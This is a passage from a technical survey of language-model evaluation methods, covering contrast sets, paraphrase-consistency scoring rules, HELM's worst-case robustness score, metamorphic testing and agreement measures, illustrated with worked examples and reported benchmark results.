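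*LastingBench* (2025) comes closer to testing the same ability in newer models. The study rewrote benchmark questions to contradict the originals and measured how often a model still gave the old answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, Claude 3 Haiku did so 40% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Phi-4 showed similar tendencies. All three models came out in 2024. This measure doesn't need a new gold answer, as long as the old one is wrong for the new question. If a rewrite fails to rule out the old answer, the measure understates the model's ability.

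*LastingBench* attributes the repeated answers to memorised test data. They could equally come from reading errors, since the model received the passage with the old answer each time.

### Why the two kinds of set need separate scores

Suppose a model says yes to every question in a yes/no benchmark where half the gold answers are yes. If each question comes with a paraphrase, the model gets both versions right whenever the answer is yes, so its all-correct score is 50%. Its *self-agreement*, meaning how far its answers within a set match each other, is perfect. If each question instead comes with a variant that has the opposite answer, the model gets exactly one question in each pair right, so its all-correct score is 0%.

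By comparison, a system that tosses a coin for every answer gets both versions right 25% of the time, whether the two gold answers match or differ.

| System | Accuracy on single questions | All-correct, same answer | All-correct, opposite answers | All-correct, equal numbers of both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says yes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

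The last column shows why to report the two kinds separately. Pooling them gives 25% both to a system that never changes its answer and to one that changes it at random, although these systems have opposite faults.

Adding paraphrases does not help catch the system that always says yes. With nine paraphrases per question, its all-correct score stays at 50%, while the coin-tosser's drops to about 0.1%. Adding a single answer-changing variant per question lowers the always-yes system's score to zero.

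The faults also need different fixes. A model that changes its answer under a paraphrase is reacting to something irrelevant, which training it to answer paraphrases consistently is meant to correct. The same training could conceivably worsen the other fault, in which a model misses a relevant change to the question and keeps its old answer.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a large comparison of models, makes the same division using two terms from mathematics. *Invariance* means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a misspelling or a change of capitals. *Equivariance* means that the output changes with the input when it should. For both, HELM counts a model's worst result across the versions.

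HELM measures invariance on 14 of its 16 main tasks but equivariance on only two, BoolQ and IMDb. A program can add typing errors to any text, but there is no general method for changing what a text means and working out the new right answer, so HELM depends on contrast sets that people had already written. It also drops the BoolQ variants whose answer stays the same. With those variants included, a model could fail a set through a lack of either invariance or equivariance. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (2023) adopted this design and the same two datasets to compare ChatGPT with InstructGPT and GLM-130B.

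Real models can be nearly as lopsided as the one that always outputs yes. In *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2020) altered sentence pairs from MNLI, an inference dataset with the same three labels as SNLI. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano". Changing the first sentence to "Alice may be driving a car" removes the contradiction, so the label becomes neutral. If both sentences take the form "It is Alice who is driving a car", the label stays the same. They tested RoBERTa-large, which had not been trained on any altered pairs.

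| Change | Label afterwards | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sentences in the passive | Same as before | 95.3% | 91.0% |
| Both sentences in the form "It is Alice who ..." | Same as before | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| One sentence in the past, the other in the future | Neutral | 91.6% or 93.2%, depending on the order | 42.0% or 5.4% |
| "May" added to the first sentence | Neutral | 90.9% | 15.1% |

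RoBERTa-large did well on altered sentences when the label stayed the same and very badly when it changed. Averaging all these rows would make it look as if the model had moderate trouble with altered sentences in general.

Some of this failure comes from the labels, which were assigned by a rule, sometimes wrongly. For example, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", even though one is about the past and the other about the future. Three experts reviewed 100 altered pairs and agreed with the rule on 92% of the pairs whose label it kept, but on only 76% of those whose label it changed. A model that judged like the experts would therefore score around 76% on the label-changing pairs. RoBERTa-large scores far below that in every case, so wrong labels can explain only part of the failure.

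### Building contrast sets by program

Writing variants by hand is slow, but Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could do the difficult part, which is changing the input so that the right answer changes. A program would have to determine when the right answer changes, which usually means that it can already do the task. Most later methods avoid this problem by editing a structured description of the input and deriving the new answer from it by rule.

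Visual questions are the simplest case. A *scene graph* lists the objects in a picture with their properties and relations. If it records a red cup to the left of a plate, a program can write a question about the cup's position, swap "left" for "right" and get both answers from the graph. Bitton and colleagues produced contrast sets this way in 2021. But somebody must first provide an accurate graph for every picture.

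Li and colleagues applied the approach to grammar. Their program uses a hand-built grammar of English to parse a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. It then changes one feature of the representation, such as the tense, and uses the grammar to generate every sentence that fits the result. If there are several, GPT-2 picks the most natural one. Most output is well formed because the grammar produces only sentences that it accepts. However, the program could handle only 21.0% of the pairs in MNLI and 19.7% of those in SNLI.

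The program can also produce training data. After training on altered pairs as well as the originals, RoBERTa-large scored above 99% on each of the three label-changing edits, with no loss on the originals. But experts accepted only about three quarters of those labels, so the model had probably learned the program's labeling rule. In the altered training data, "may" in the first sentence always went with the label neutral, so the program had added a new shortcut to the dataset.

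The most ambitious of these methods, *Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021), alters the reasoning a question requires. A trained model first breaks the question into steps. For example, "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" becomes three steps: find when the first gallery was founded, find when the second was founded, and pick the earlier. A rule then changes a step, and another model turns the steps back into a question. If the last step becomes "the difference of the two", the new question is "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?"

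The new answer sometimes follows directly from the edit. When "first" becomes "last", the answer changes to the other gallery, and when a true "are both" becomes "are neither", it changes from yes to no. In other cases, a reading-comprehension model has to answer the question's steps one at a time. This was necessary for 5.8% of the answers on DROP and 61.8% on HotpotQA, so most of HotpotQA's new gold answers depend partly on a model's answers about the passage.

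The method produced 61,231 variants for DROP and 8,488 for HotpotQA. In a sample, crowd workers judged 85% of the DROP variants and 89% of the HotpotQA variants to be valid. Validity depended heavily on the type of edit. On DROP, workers accepted 97.2% of the questions that turned a number into a yes/no comparison ("more than two teams?") but only 55.1% of those whose last step was changed to a different operation.

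TASE, a model built for DROP, fell from 83.5 F1 on the originals to 54.8 on the variants, and its all-correct score was 35.7%. On variants that the workers had approved, it scored 65.9 F1, compared with 57.3 on an unchecked sample with the same mix of edits. So roughly 9 points of the fall came from faulty variants, and a gap of about 18 points remained between the originals and the approved variants. People needed a median of 31 seconds to check a variant, which is still quicker than writing one.

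Training on generated variants raised TASE's all-correct score on this kind of test from 35.7% to 48.9%. But when Geva and colleagues tested the retrained model on the DROP variants that Gardner's team had written by hand, its F1 barely changed, from 60.4 to 61.1. Both collections contain small edits to DROP questions, so this is strong evidence that passing a contrast set is a poor guide to how a model handles edits the set doesn't contain.

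Language models can now write the variants directly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model a premise, a hypothesis and a target label, and tells it to change the premise as little as possible to make the label correct, without changing the hypothesis. The study uses the resulting variants as training data. For testing, *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write sets of 3,000 examples each for SNLI. By comparison, people wrote 217 variants for PERSPECTRUM.

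This brings back the difficulty that the structured methods avoided. The model that writes a variant also supplies its gold answer, so the model's errors can end up in the gold answers. A better model may then fail the set because it answered correctly. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) warns that such sets can carry over the generating model's biases. It proposes that researchers use generated variants to find out what kind of input a model gets wrong, and that people then write variants to examine this weakness closely. That gives up some of the independence that Gardner and colleagues wanted, because a particular model's failures determine what people write. The approach seems reasonable for diagnosing that model, but poor for comparing it with others.

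### Contrast sets for robots

Small edits also save work when testing robots that follow instructions. Testing a physical robot on unrelated tasks means rearranging the room each time, while a new instruction can be given without moving anything. In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) change either the instruction or the scene. Either kind of change may or may not require the robot to behave differently.

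In a simulator where an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table, the researchers used only edits that call for different behaviour. They did not reset the table between runs, so if the required result had stayed the same, the blocks might already have been in place. The arm did well when the researchers moved the block it had to push, but much worse when they reversed the direction in the instruction. When they changed "right" to "left", the arm still pushed the block to the right. Testing with only the changed instructions gave too low an estimate of the arm's average performance over the full test.

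## Turning the answers in a set into one score

After a grader marks each of a model's answers to a set right or wrong, researchers need a rule for turning those marks into one score. The marks take the same form whether the set holds paraphrases, contrasting questions or instructions for a robot arm. The choice of rule matters because the same answers can score 50% under one common rule and 90% under another.

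Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the mark for version *j* of set *i*, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each set has *k* versions, and version 1 is the original. Every rule below gives a set a score from 0 to 1, and a model's benchmark result is the average of its set scores.

| Rule | Score of set *i* | Meaning of the average over sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original only | *s*ᵢ₁ | Ordinary accuracy, the share of originals the model gets right |
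| Mean accuracy | (*s*ᵢ₁ + … + *s*ᵢₖ) / *k* | Average share of right answers within a set |
| Majority | 1 if more than half the marks are 1, otherwise 0 | Share of sets with more right answers than wrong ones |
| All-correct | min(*s*ᵢ₁, …, *s*ᵢₖ) | Share of sets with no wrong answer |
| Any-correct | max(*s*ᵢ₁, …, *s*ᵢₖ) | Share of sets with at least one right answer |

If each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, the minimum score in a set is 1 only when every answer is correct. Averaging the minimum over all sets therefore gives the share of sets without an error. Averaging the maximum gives the share of sets with at least one correct answer.

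Suppose a benchmark has ten sets of four versions each, and a model gives these answers:

| Number of sets | Right answers in each | Original only | Mean | Majority | All-correct | Any-correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 of 4, original right | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 of 4, original right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 of 4, original wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
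| 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Benchmark score** | | **80%** | **72.5%** | **70%** | **50%** | **90%** |

The other scores can be no lower than the all-correct score and no higher than the any-correct score. Ordinary accuracy can be higher or lower than the mean. Here it is higher because in three sets the model got the original right but got a variant wrong.

Models may more often score higher with a benchmark's original wording than with paraphrases of it. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated how four older OpenAI models, up to GPT-3.5-Turbo, performed on ten simple language tasks under varied instructions. In 72.5% of cases, a model did better with the benchmark's own instructions than it did on average over the paraphrases. Davinci, the oldest of the four, scored an average of 21 points higher with the benchmark's wording.

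The majority rule needs a convention for ties, and in the table a set with two right and two wrong answers counts as wrong. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026) describe a voting version of the rule in *CAT*, alongside their own measures, in which a set passes if the model's most frequent answer is the gold answer. If the two wrong answers in the tied set differ from each other, the gold answer has two votes and each wrong answer has one, so the set passes and the score rises from 70% to 80%. Voting only works when all the versions share a gold answer, so it cannot score a contrast set.

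### Moving the pass mark

The any-correct, majority and all-correct rules differ only in how many right answers they require. Cavalin and colleagues make that number adjustable by picking a threshold *c* between 0 and 1 and counting the sets in which the share of right answers is at least *c*. In the ten-set example, 90% of sets have at least one right answer, 80% at least two, 70% at least three and 50% all four.

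The average of those four figures is 72.5%, the same as the mean accuracy. This always holds when there are as many thresholds as versions, because a set with three right answers out of four passes three of the four thresholds and so contributes three quarters. Mean accuracy therefore gives every possible pass mark equal weight, while all-correct scoring puts all the weight on the highest.

The curve of score against threshold starts at 100%, because every set has at least zero right answers, and falls to the all-correct score. Cavalin and colleagues drew such curves for eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: four medical models and the four general models they were built from. They shuffled the options of each multiple-choice question into ten orders and always took the model's most probable output, so random sampling did not affect the results.

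Some models' scores differed more at the strict end of the curves than elsewhere. On the medical exam questions of MedQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct stood out from Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medical model built on it, when all ten answers had to be right. At the lenient end, most models scored below random guessing on the other three benchmarks.

Under the any-correct rule, a random guesser that sees a four-option question in ten different orders gets credit 94% of the time, because it needs only one right answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten orders gets no credit. The rule therefore rewards inconsistency, and a high score under it means little unless it is compared with the score from random guessing.

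Cavalin and colleagues warn that a high threshold may penalise a model too heavily, while a low one overstates its accuracy. An outside requirement, such as a regulation on the use of models in medicine, may set the threshold. If there is no such requirement, they suggest looking at the whole curve, and they offer a single index, CORE, to summarise it. CORE multiplies the area under the curve by a measure of how closely the curve follows that of a perfect model, which stays at 100%.

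The index seems less useful than the curve. As argued above, the area is nearly equal to mean accuracy. The other factor depends on dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between two curves and comes in several forms. If the form used adds up the gaps at each threshold, this factor also equals mean accuracy, and CORE is close to mean accuracy squared. CORE would then barely distinguish a model that gets half of every set right from one that gets half the sets entirely right, which is the difference such an index ought to capture. A form that squares the gaps before adding them would separate the two.

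### HELM's worst-case score

The best-known use of the minimum is the robustness score in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). It takes any measure *m* of how good an answer is, applies it to every altered version of an input, and keeps the lowest value:

Robustness = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ *m*(model(*T*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is one of *n* test inputs, *y*ᵢ is its gold answer, and *T*₁ to *T*ₖ are the alterations, such as adding typing errors or removing capitals. If *m* gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the result is the all-correct score. HELM uses the same minimum to measure fairness, but there the alterations change the dialect of a text or the race or gender of the people in it.

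The meaning of the score depends on whether the minimum includes the unaltered original. HELM's minimum does, because its appendix on robustness specifies that the alterations always include one that leaves the input unchanged. The software also has a setting for keeping the originals. CRFM's *Code Structure*, a developer guide from the Stanford centre that created HELM, gives an example configuration that replaces each space with five spaces and keeps the original test inputs alongside the altered ones. The appendix is the better authority on scoring, because the setting controls only which inputs the model receives and the guide is marked as possibly out of date.

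When the minimum includes the original, a model's robustness can never exceed its ordinary accuracy. The difference between the two is the average amount by which the score on the worst version of an input falls below the score on the original. In the ten-set example, the difference is 80 − 50 = 30 points, because in three sets the model got the original right and a variant wrong. Dividing robustness by accuracy gives the share of sets with a correct original in which the model also got every variant right. In the example, this is five of eight sets, or 62.5%.

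The gap between accuracy and robustness reflects unstable answers only in sets where the model gets the original right. In one of the ten sets, the model got the original wrong and a variant right. Its answers there are just as unstable, but the set scores zero on both measures, so it adds nothing to the gap. The gap can therefore be small even when the model's answers are unstable on many questions whose originals it gets wrong.

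The ceiling partly explains the strong correlations that HELM reports between accuracy and robustness across its tasks. A model that gets 40% of originals right cannot have a robustness above 40%, so weak models would score low on both even if alterations affected all models equally. The exceptions are more informative, such as TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, it had the third-highest accuracy at 72.6%, but its robustness was only 38.9%.

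TNLG v2's drop of about 34 points can combine the effects of several kinds of alteration, not just typing errors, because the minimum picks the worst version separately for each question. If lower case reduces the score on one question and a misspelling reduces it on the next, both losses count in full, even though each kind of alteration alone may have lowered the average much less.

### Answers that are partly right

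HELM's formula also covers partly right answers. Many benchmarks score short answers with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the model's words that are in the gold answer, with *recall*, the share of the gold answer's words that are in the model's answer. If the gold answer is "New York City" and the model answers "New York", precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 2 × 1 × ⅔ ÷ (1 + ⅔) = 0.8.

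One can take the minimum of such scores, as HELM does, or first turn each score into a pass or a fail. Geva and colleagues, whose program builds contrast sets by changing the steps of a question, count an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.8. A set passes if the original and every variant reach that level. The answer "New York" has an F1 of exactly 0.8, so it passes. It would fail under the rule that Gardner's team used for its ten contrast sets, which requires an F1 above 0.8.

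Three sets show how the methods differ:

| F1 of the four answers | Mean | Minimum | All at least 0.8? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.7 | No |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | No |

With the threshold, a slightly incomplete answer counts the same as a completely wrong one, and four mediocre answers score higher than three perfect ones and a fair one. The minimum separates the last two sets, but it is more sensitive to phrasing. F1 compares words, so a correct answer can lose points if its phrasing differs from the gold answer's. Every such loss lowers the set's score under the minimum, but has no effect under the threshold as long as F1 stays high enough. For short factual answers, where a drop in F1 is often only a matter of phrasing, the threshold seems the better choice, and its result has the advantage of being a share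 of sets. For longer texts, no natural cut-off exists, so a researcher who sets one should report how the score changes when it moves.

A set can include a variant whose exact gold answer is unknown, as long as the answer must meet a known condition. When Geva and colleagues turn a question about the sum of two non-negative numbers into one about their difference, the new answer cannot be larger than the old one. If an edit produces a yes/no question, the answer has to be yes or no. Each condition is marked 0 or 1, like any other answer in the set. Including these conditions can lower the all-correct score but not raise it, since they add ways to fail. They lowered the score of TASE, a model built for the reading benchmark DROP, from 35.7% to 33.7%. A mark of 1 on such a variant is weaker evidence that the model answered correctly, because a wrong number can easily satisfy the condition.

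### Three benchmarks that score by group

BRAINTEASER, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, is a multiple-choice benchmark of puzzles that mislead the reader. In one, a man shaves every day but keeps a long beard because he is a barber. Each puzzle has a paraphrase and a variant that moves the trick to a new situation. The barber puzzle's variant describes someone who goes to class every day but never does any homework because he is the teacher. The benchmark reports accuracy on each version separately, along with two scores that count a set only if every answer is correct. One covers the original and its paraphrase, and the other covers all three versions.

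Reporting both scores is sensible because they measure different things. A model that passes the pair but fails the trio may have memorised the barber puzzle, which is easy to find online, and recognised the reworded version. It could also have solved that puzzle by reasoning and found the teacher puzzle harder. The group score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, although much lower accuracy on the new situations than on the originals would suggest the second explanation.

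MMBench, from Liu and colleagues (2023), tests models that answer questions about images. Its *circular evaluation* repeats a multiple-choice question with *N* options until it has been asked *N* times, shifting every option by one place each time. If a picture shows a dog and the options are cat, dog, horse and sheep, the correct letter is B at first, then A, D and C. The model gets the point only if it chooses the dog in all four rounds. Because the correct letter changes while the question's meaning stays the same, a model that always answers A is right in exactly one round out of four, which gives it 25% under ordinary scoring and zero under circular evaluation.

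Under the all-correct rule, unlike the other rules, the evaluator can skip the remaining rounds as soon as a model gives a wrong answer, because the set has already failed. Testing a weak model therefore takes little more work than it would with a single round per question. However, the skipped rounds have no marks, so the evaluator cannot compute the mean afterwards.

ReCode (Wang et al., 2022) applies the idea to programming. The model receives the beginning of a function and a description of what it should do, and has to complete the code. Tests then check whether the program works. ReCode alters the description, the function's name, or the layout or syntax of the given code in ways that should not change what the program has to do.

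Researchers usually score code with *pass@k*, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* programs from the same prompt passes the tests. ReCode's robust pass rate also takes the worst result across *s* altered prompts. It groups the model's first program for every altered prompt, then the second for every prompt, and so on. An attempt succeeds only if all *s* programs in its group pass. With five altered prompts and one attempt each, the score is the share of problems on which all five programs pass.

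With more attempts, the score combines a strict rule with a lenient one, since a problem needs success on every prompt but in only one of the *k* attempts. Matching attempts by number is also somewhat arbitrary when the model samples its programs at random, because the third program for one prompt has no special connection to the third for another. A model could solve every version of a problem and still get no credit if it never solves them all on the same attempt.

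ReCode takes the minimum over the altered prompts only, so its robust pass rate can be higher than the pass rate on the original prompts. This cannot happen under HELM's definition. A separate ReCode measure counts changes in both directions, including problems that a model fails in the original wording but solves in an altered one.

### Matching the rule to the decision

The three scores that Mizrahi and colleagues propose for different uses have simple formulas. For one model and one task, let MaxP be the accuracy under the best single instruction and AvgP the average accuracy over all the instructions. Their combined score for chatbots is

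CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP))

On a task about rhyming words, two models from 2023, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B, shared the highest MaxP at 0.74. Their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15, so their combined scores are about 0.32 and 0.30. Either model could suit a firm that has time to find the right instruction, but not one that lets users write their own prompts. Since the best of many results is partly luck, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen instruction on new examples.

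The choice affected rankings as well as scores. In tests of 16 open models, the top three under the benchmark's own instructions differed from the top three by average or maximum score for the vast majority of tasks. Models derived from Meta's LLaMA kept up with those derived from Google's T5 on the maximum but tended to fall behind on the average, because they did extremely poorly on many paraphrases.

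MaxP resembles the any-correct score but can be much lower. MaxP uses the same instruction for every question, while the any-correct score can use a different version for each. Model 1 in the opening example got one question right only in the original wording and the other only in the variant, so its MaxP is 50% but its any-correct score is 100%. A developer can choose an instruction in advance but cannot know which wording will work for each new question, so the any-correct score overstates the accuracy the developer can achieve.

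The any-correct score suits a user who can easily check answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can rephrase a request until the code passes, and the score estimates how often that works within *k* tries. A right answer that appears once is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. In that case, a system could send several wordings to the model and return the most common answer. The voting form of the majority rule measures how well such a system would do.

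Mean accuracy is suited to predicting how users will fare. The original-only score is mainly useful for comparison with published results, since most of those come from a single wording.

All-correct scoring fits decisions in which one failure is enough to change one's mind. The two nurses asking about the same dose face such a decision, and so does a researcher who claims that a model understands negation, since ignoring "not" in one version is a reason to doubt the claim. In both cases the versions need careful checking first. Mizrahi and colleagues found that about 10% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and 16% for another were faulty, yet removing them hardly changed how the models ranked by maximum, average or combined score. But if all-correct scoring were used with so many unchecked paraphrases, the failures would largely be caused by faulty paraphrases.

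### What all-correct scoring throws away

The all-correct score ignores partial success. In the ten-set example, all five failing sets score zero, although the model answered three of the four versions correctly in two of them and none correctly in another. If a new release of the model answered three of the four versions correctly in every failing set, mean accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 87.5%, but the all-correct score would stay at 50%.

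Geva and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a general question-answering model from 2020, on their DROP variants, both as released and after further training on DROP. After the further training, its mean F1 on the variants fell from 34.9 to 8.1, but its all-correct score barely changed, going from 4.4% to 5.1%. The all-correct score alone would not have shown the drop.

The usual reply is that partial success on closely related questions may not reflect partial ability, and the same case supports it. About 92% of the DROP variants were yes/no questions, and random guessing would get half of those right. An F1 of 34.9 is below that, so the released model's extra successes are little evidence that it reads well. The mean did reveal a different problem. DROP itself contains no yes/no questions, and further training on it had probably taught the model to stop answering yes or no. That is useful to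 know, but it concerns the form of the answers and doesn't show that the released model was better at the reasoning the variants were meant to test.

The reply is more convincing for some kinds of set than for others. In a pair of yes/no questions with opposite answers, giving half a point for one right answer would reward a model for ignoring the edit. But in a set of paraphrases, three right answers out of four probably do reflect some ability. The objection seems largely right there, and an all-correct score is misleading unless the mean is reported with it.

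Evaluators can also avoid the dispute by publishing how many sets had each number of right answers. For the ten sets, the counts from four right answers down to none are 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. A reader can calculate the mean, the all-correct and any-correct scores, and the score at every threshold in between from these counts. The only other figure the reader needs is the accuracy on the originals. Evaluators have to mark every version to get the counts, so they can't stop at the first error, which MMBench allows.

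## Scoring a set by comparing its answers with each other

Every rule in the previous section needs gold answers, because it depends on whether each answer is right or wrong. Other scores don't need them and check only whether the answers in a set relate to each other as they should. A model should give the same answer to meaning-preserving variants and different answers to answer-changing ones. If it answers 366 to one wording of the leap-year question and 365 to another, we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the correct one.

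### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers were comparing a program's outputs with each other long before language models. Ordinary software testing assumes a *test oracle*, a way to tell whether an output is correct, but many programs have no practical oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed deriving new test inputs from old ones and checking the outputs against each other.

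One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large road map, nobody can easily confirm that a route from A to B is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from B to A must be the same, so a tester can swap the two ends and compare the distances. The tester can also pick a point C on the route that the program returned and ask for the distances from A to C and from C to B, which must add up to the original distance. Only the distances have to match, because different routes can be equally short.

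A program can pass both checks and still be wrong, for instance if it doubles every distance. Chen and colleagues therefore choose new inputs on which particular bugs would probably cause a different error than on the original input.

A *metamorphic relation* is the rule that connects the inputs to the outputs. For a program *f* and related inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it has the form

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

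A metamorphic relation requires that inputs related by *R*ᵢ produce outputs related by *R*ₒ. For paraphrases, *R*ᵢ is "has the same meaning as" and *R*ₒ is equality. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 of these relations from 44 papers. Most require equal outputs, and the next largest group requires different ones. A few require the output to shift in a particular direction. For example, adding emphatic adverbs to a review should make the predicted sentiment stronger.

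They ran 36 of the relations on three models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model built on Mixtral. Across roughly 560,000 groups of related inputs, the outputs broke the relation 18% of the time on average, and 14% of the time for GPT-4. In one case GPT-4 labelled a premise and hypothesis "neutral" but labelled a paraphrase of the pair "entailment".

These rates depend heavily on how demanding the relation is. One relation applies when a first sentence implies a second and the second implies a third. It requires only that the model not call the first and third contradictory, and the models broke it in about 0% of groups. The highest rate, 80%, came from swapping two entities in a one-way relationship. If a text says that Ann employs Ben, the model should report the reverse relationship when asked about Ben and Ann rather than Ann and Ben.

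Some violations are also false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and traced most of the false alarms to the difficulty of stating exact relations for language. Hermes 2, one of the models under test, also wrote the more complex variants. Comparing the model's answers with gold answers exposed more faults overall, but checking the relations exposed some that a gold answer for the original would miss, because a model can get the original right and a variant wrong.

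*LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software from this study, calls metamorphic testing of language models "unexpectedly underexplored". That is fair for work that uses the term "metamorphic testing", but benchmark researchers have done much the same thing under the names "consistency" and "invariance". They usually have gold answers, so they can compare the two families of scores directly.

### Three scores for the same pairs

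*CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) tests models that answer questions about photographs. It compares a model's answers to the two versions of each test item. In four of the six tests, both versions have the same correct answer. For example, one question asks whether a black vehicle is a van or a truck, and the second version names the truck first. In the other two tests, the correct answers are opposite, as in "Are there any apples in this picture?" and "Are there no apples in this picture?"

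Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the gold answers to a pair and *â*₁ and *â*₂ the model's answers. The bracket 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all *K* pairs.

| Score | Formula | Needs gold answers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | (1/2*K*) Σ (𝟙[*â*₁ = *a*₁] + 𝟙[*â*₂ = *a*₂]) | Yes |
| Self-consistency, same answer expected | (1/*K*) Σ 𝟙[*â*₁ = *â*₂] | No |
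| Self-consistency, opposite answers expected | (1/*K*) Σ 𝟙[*â*₁ ≠ *â*₂] | No |
| Comprehensive accuracy | (1/*K*) Σ 𝟙[*â*₁ = *a*₁ and *â*₂ = *a*₂] | Yes |

Comprehensive accuracy is the all-correct score for sets of two. When the same answer is expected, self-consistency is self-agreement.

For yes/no questions, any two of the scores determine the third. A pair that breaks the expected relation contains exactly one right answer, because there are only two answers to choose from. A pair that satisfies it contains either two right answers or none. Accuracy is therefore the share of pairs with both right plus half the share that break the relation, which gives

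comprehensive accuracy = accuracy − (1 − self-consistency) / 2

LXMERT, the strongest of the six models that Jimenez and colleagues tested, got these results:

| Test | Expected answers | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Comprehensive accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broader or narrower word ("jacket", "clothes") | Same | 85.7% | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Rephrasing | Same | 67.8% | 83.8% | 61.9% |
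| Order of the things named | Same | 63.3% | 71.0% | 51.0% |
| Negation | Opposite | 52.3% | 28.1% | 17.0% |

In the first row, which has only yes/no questions, the formula gives 85.7 − 8.25, or about 77.5%, as reported. On negation, LXMERT's accuracy of 52.3% was close to chance, but its self-consistency and comprehensive accuracy were well below the 50% and 25% expected from random guessing. It gave the same answer to the question and its negation in 72% of pairs, so it was mostly ignoring the word "no". People were self-consistent on about 89% of these pairs.

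Training LXMERT on 95,000 more questions, built from the same templates with other photographs, raised its comprehensive accuracy on negation from 17.0% to 83.6%. This shows that the model could learn to handle the templates, but not how it would handle negation in other sentences.

Self-consistency gives credit for matching answers even when both are wrong. In the rephrasing row, LXMERT gave matching answers to 83.8% of pairs and two right answers to 61.9%, so it gave the same wrong answer twice for 21.9%. The score for opposite answers has a similar problem. If a picture contains apples, a model that answers "no" to "Are there any apples?" and "yes" to "Are there no apples?" has changed its answer as expected but got both questions wrong.

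### Agreement in larger sets

With more than two answers, agreement becomes a matter of degree, and researchers measure it in several ways. One can take the share of answers that match the most common one, or the share of all possible pairs that match. A third measure uses *entropy*, which is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they spread out. If *p*ⱼ is the share of answers equal to answer *j*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ, and 1 − *H*/log *n* turns it into an agreement score from 0 to 1 for *n* answers. For a set of four, the three measures give:

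| Answers | Most common answer | Matching pairs | Entropy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A, A, A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| A, A, A, B | 75% | 50% | 0.59 |
| A, A, B, B | 50% | 33% | 0.50 |
| A, A, B, C | 50% | 17% | 0.25 |
| A, B, C, D | 25% | 0% | 0 |

A single differing answer leaves the first measure at 75% but lowers the other two to below 60%, so an agreement figure means little unless the study gives its formula.

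Free-form answers are also hard to compare because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It is Paris". Cho's team used a small language model to score how similar two texts were, counting them as similar above 0.8 and dissimilar below 0.4. They chose these cut-offs after inspecting examples by hand. Such scores can be high even for opposites like "safe" and "not safe", so for short answers it seems better to extract the answers before comparing them.

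### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Developers sometimes use agreement in place of gold answers. If a model gives the same answer to every version of a question, they accept it, and otherwise they send it to a person. Whether this is safe depends on how many wrong answers pass this check.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured this for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. Despite the title, the models answer finance questions rather than judge answers. The test uses 200 questions from each of four datasets: two levels of an exam for financial analysts, an exam on market charts, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. All are multiple-choice except FinQA, which is free-form.

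Another model altered each question in up to ten ways, which the study calls dimensions, and wrote three variants for each:

- new order of options, new labels for options, or reworded wrong options
- a paraphrase, or a translation into Spanish, French or German
- extra true context, or irrelevant text
- swapped symmetric conditions
- a different instruction on how to reason
- a negated question, which has a different right answer

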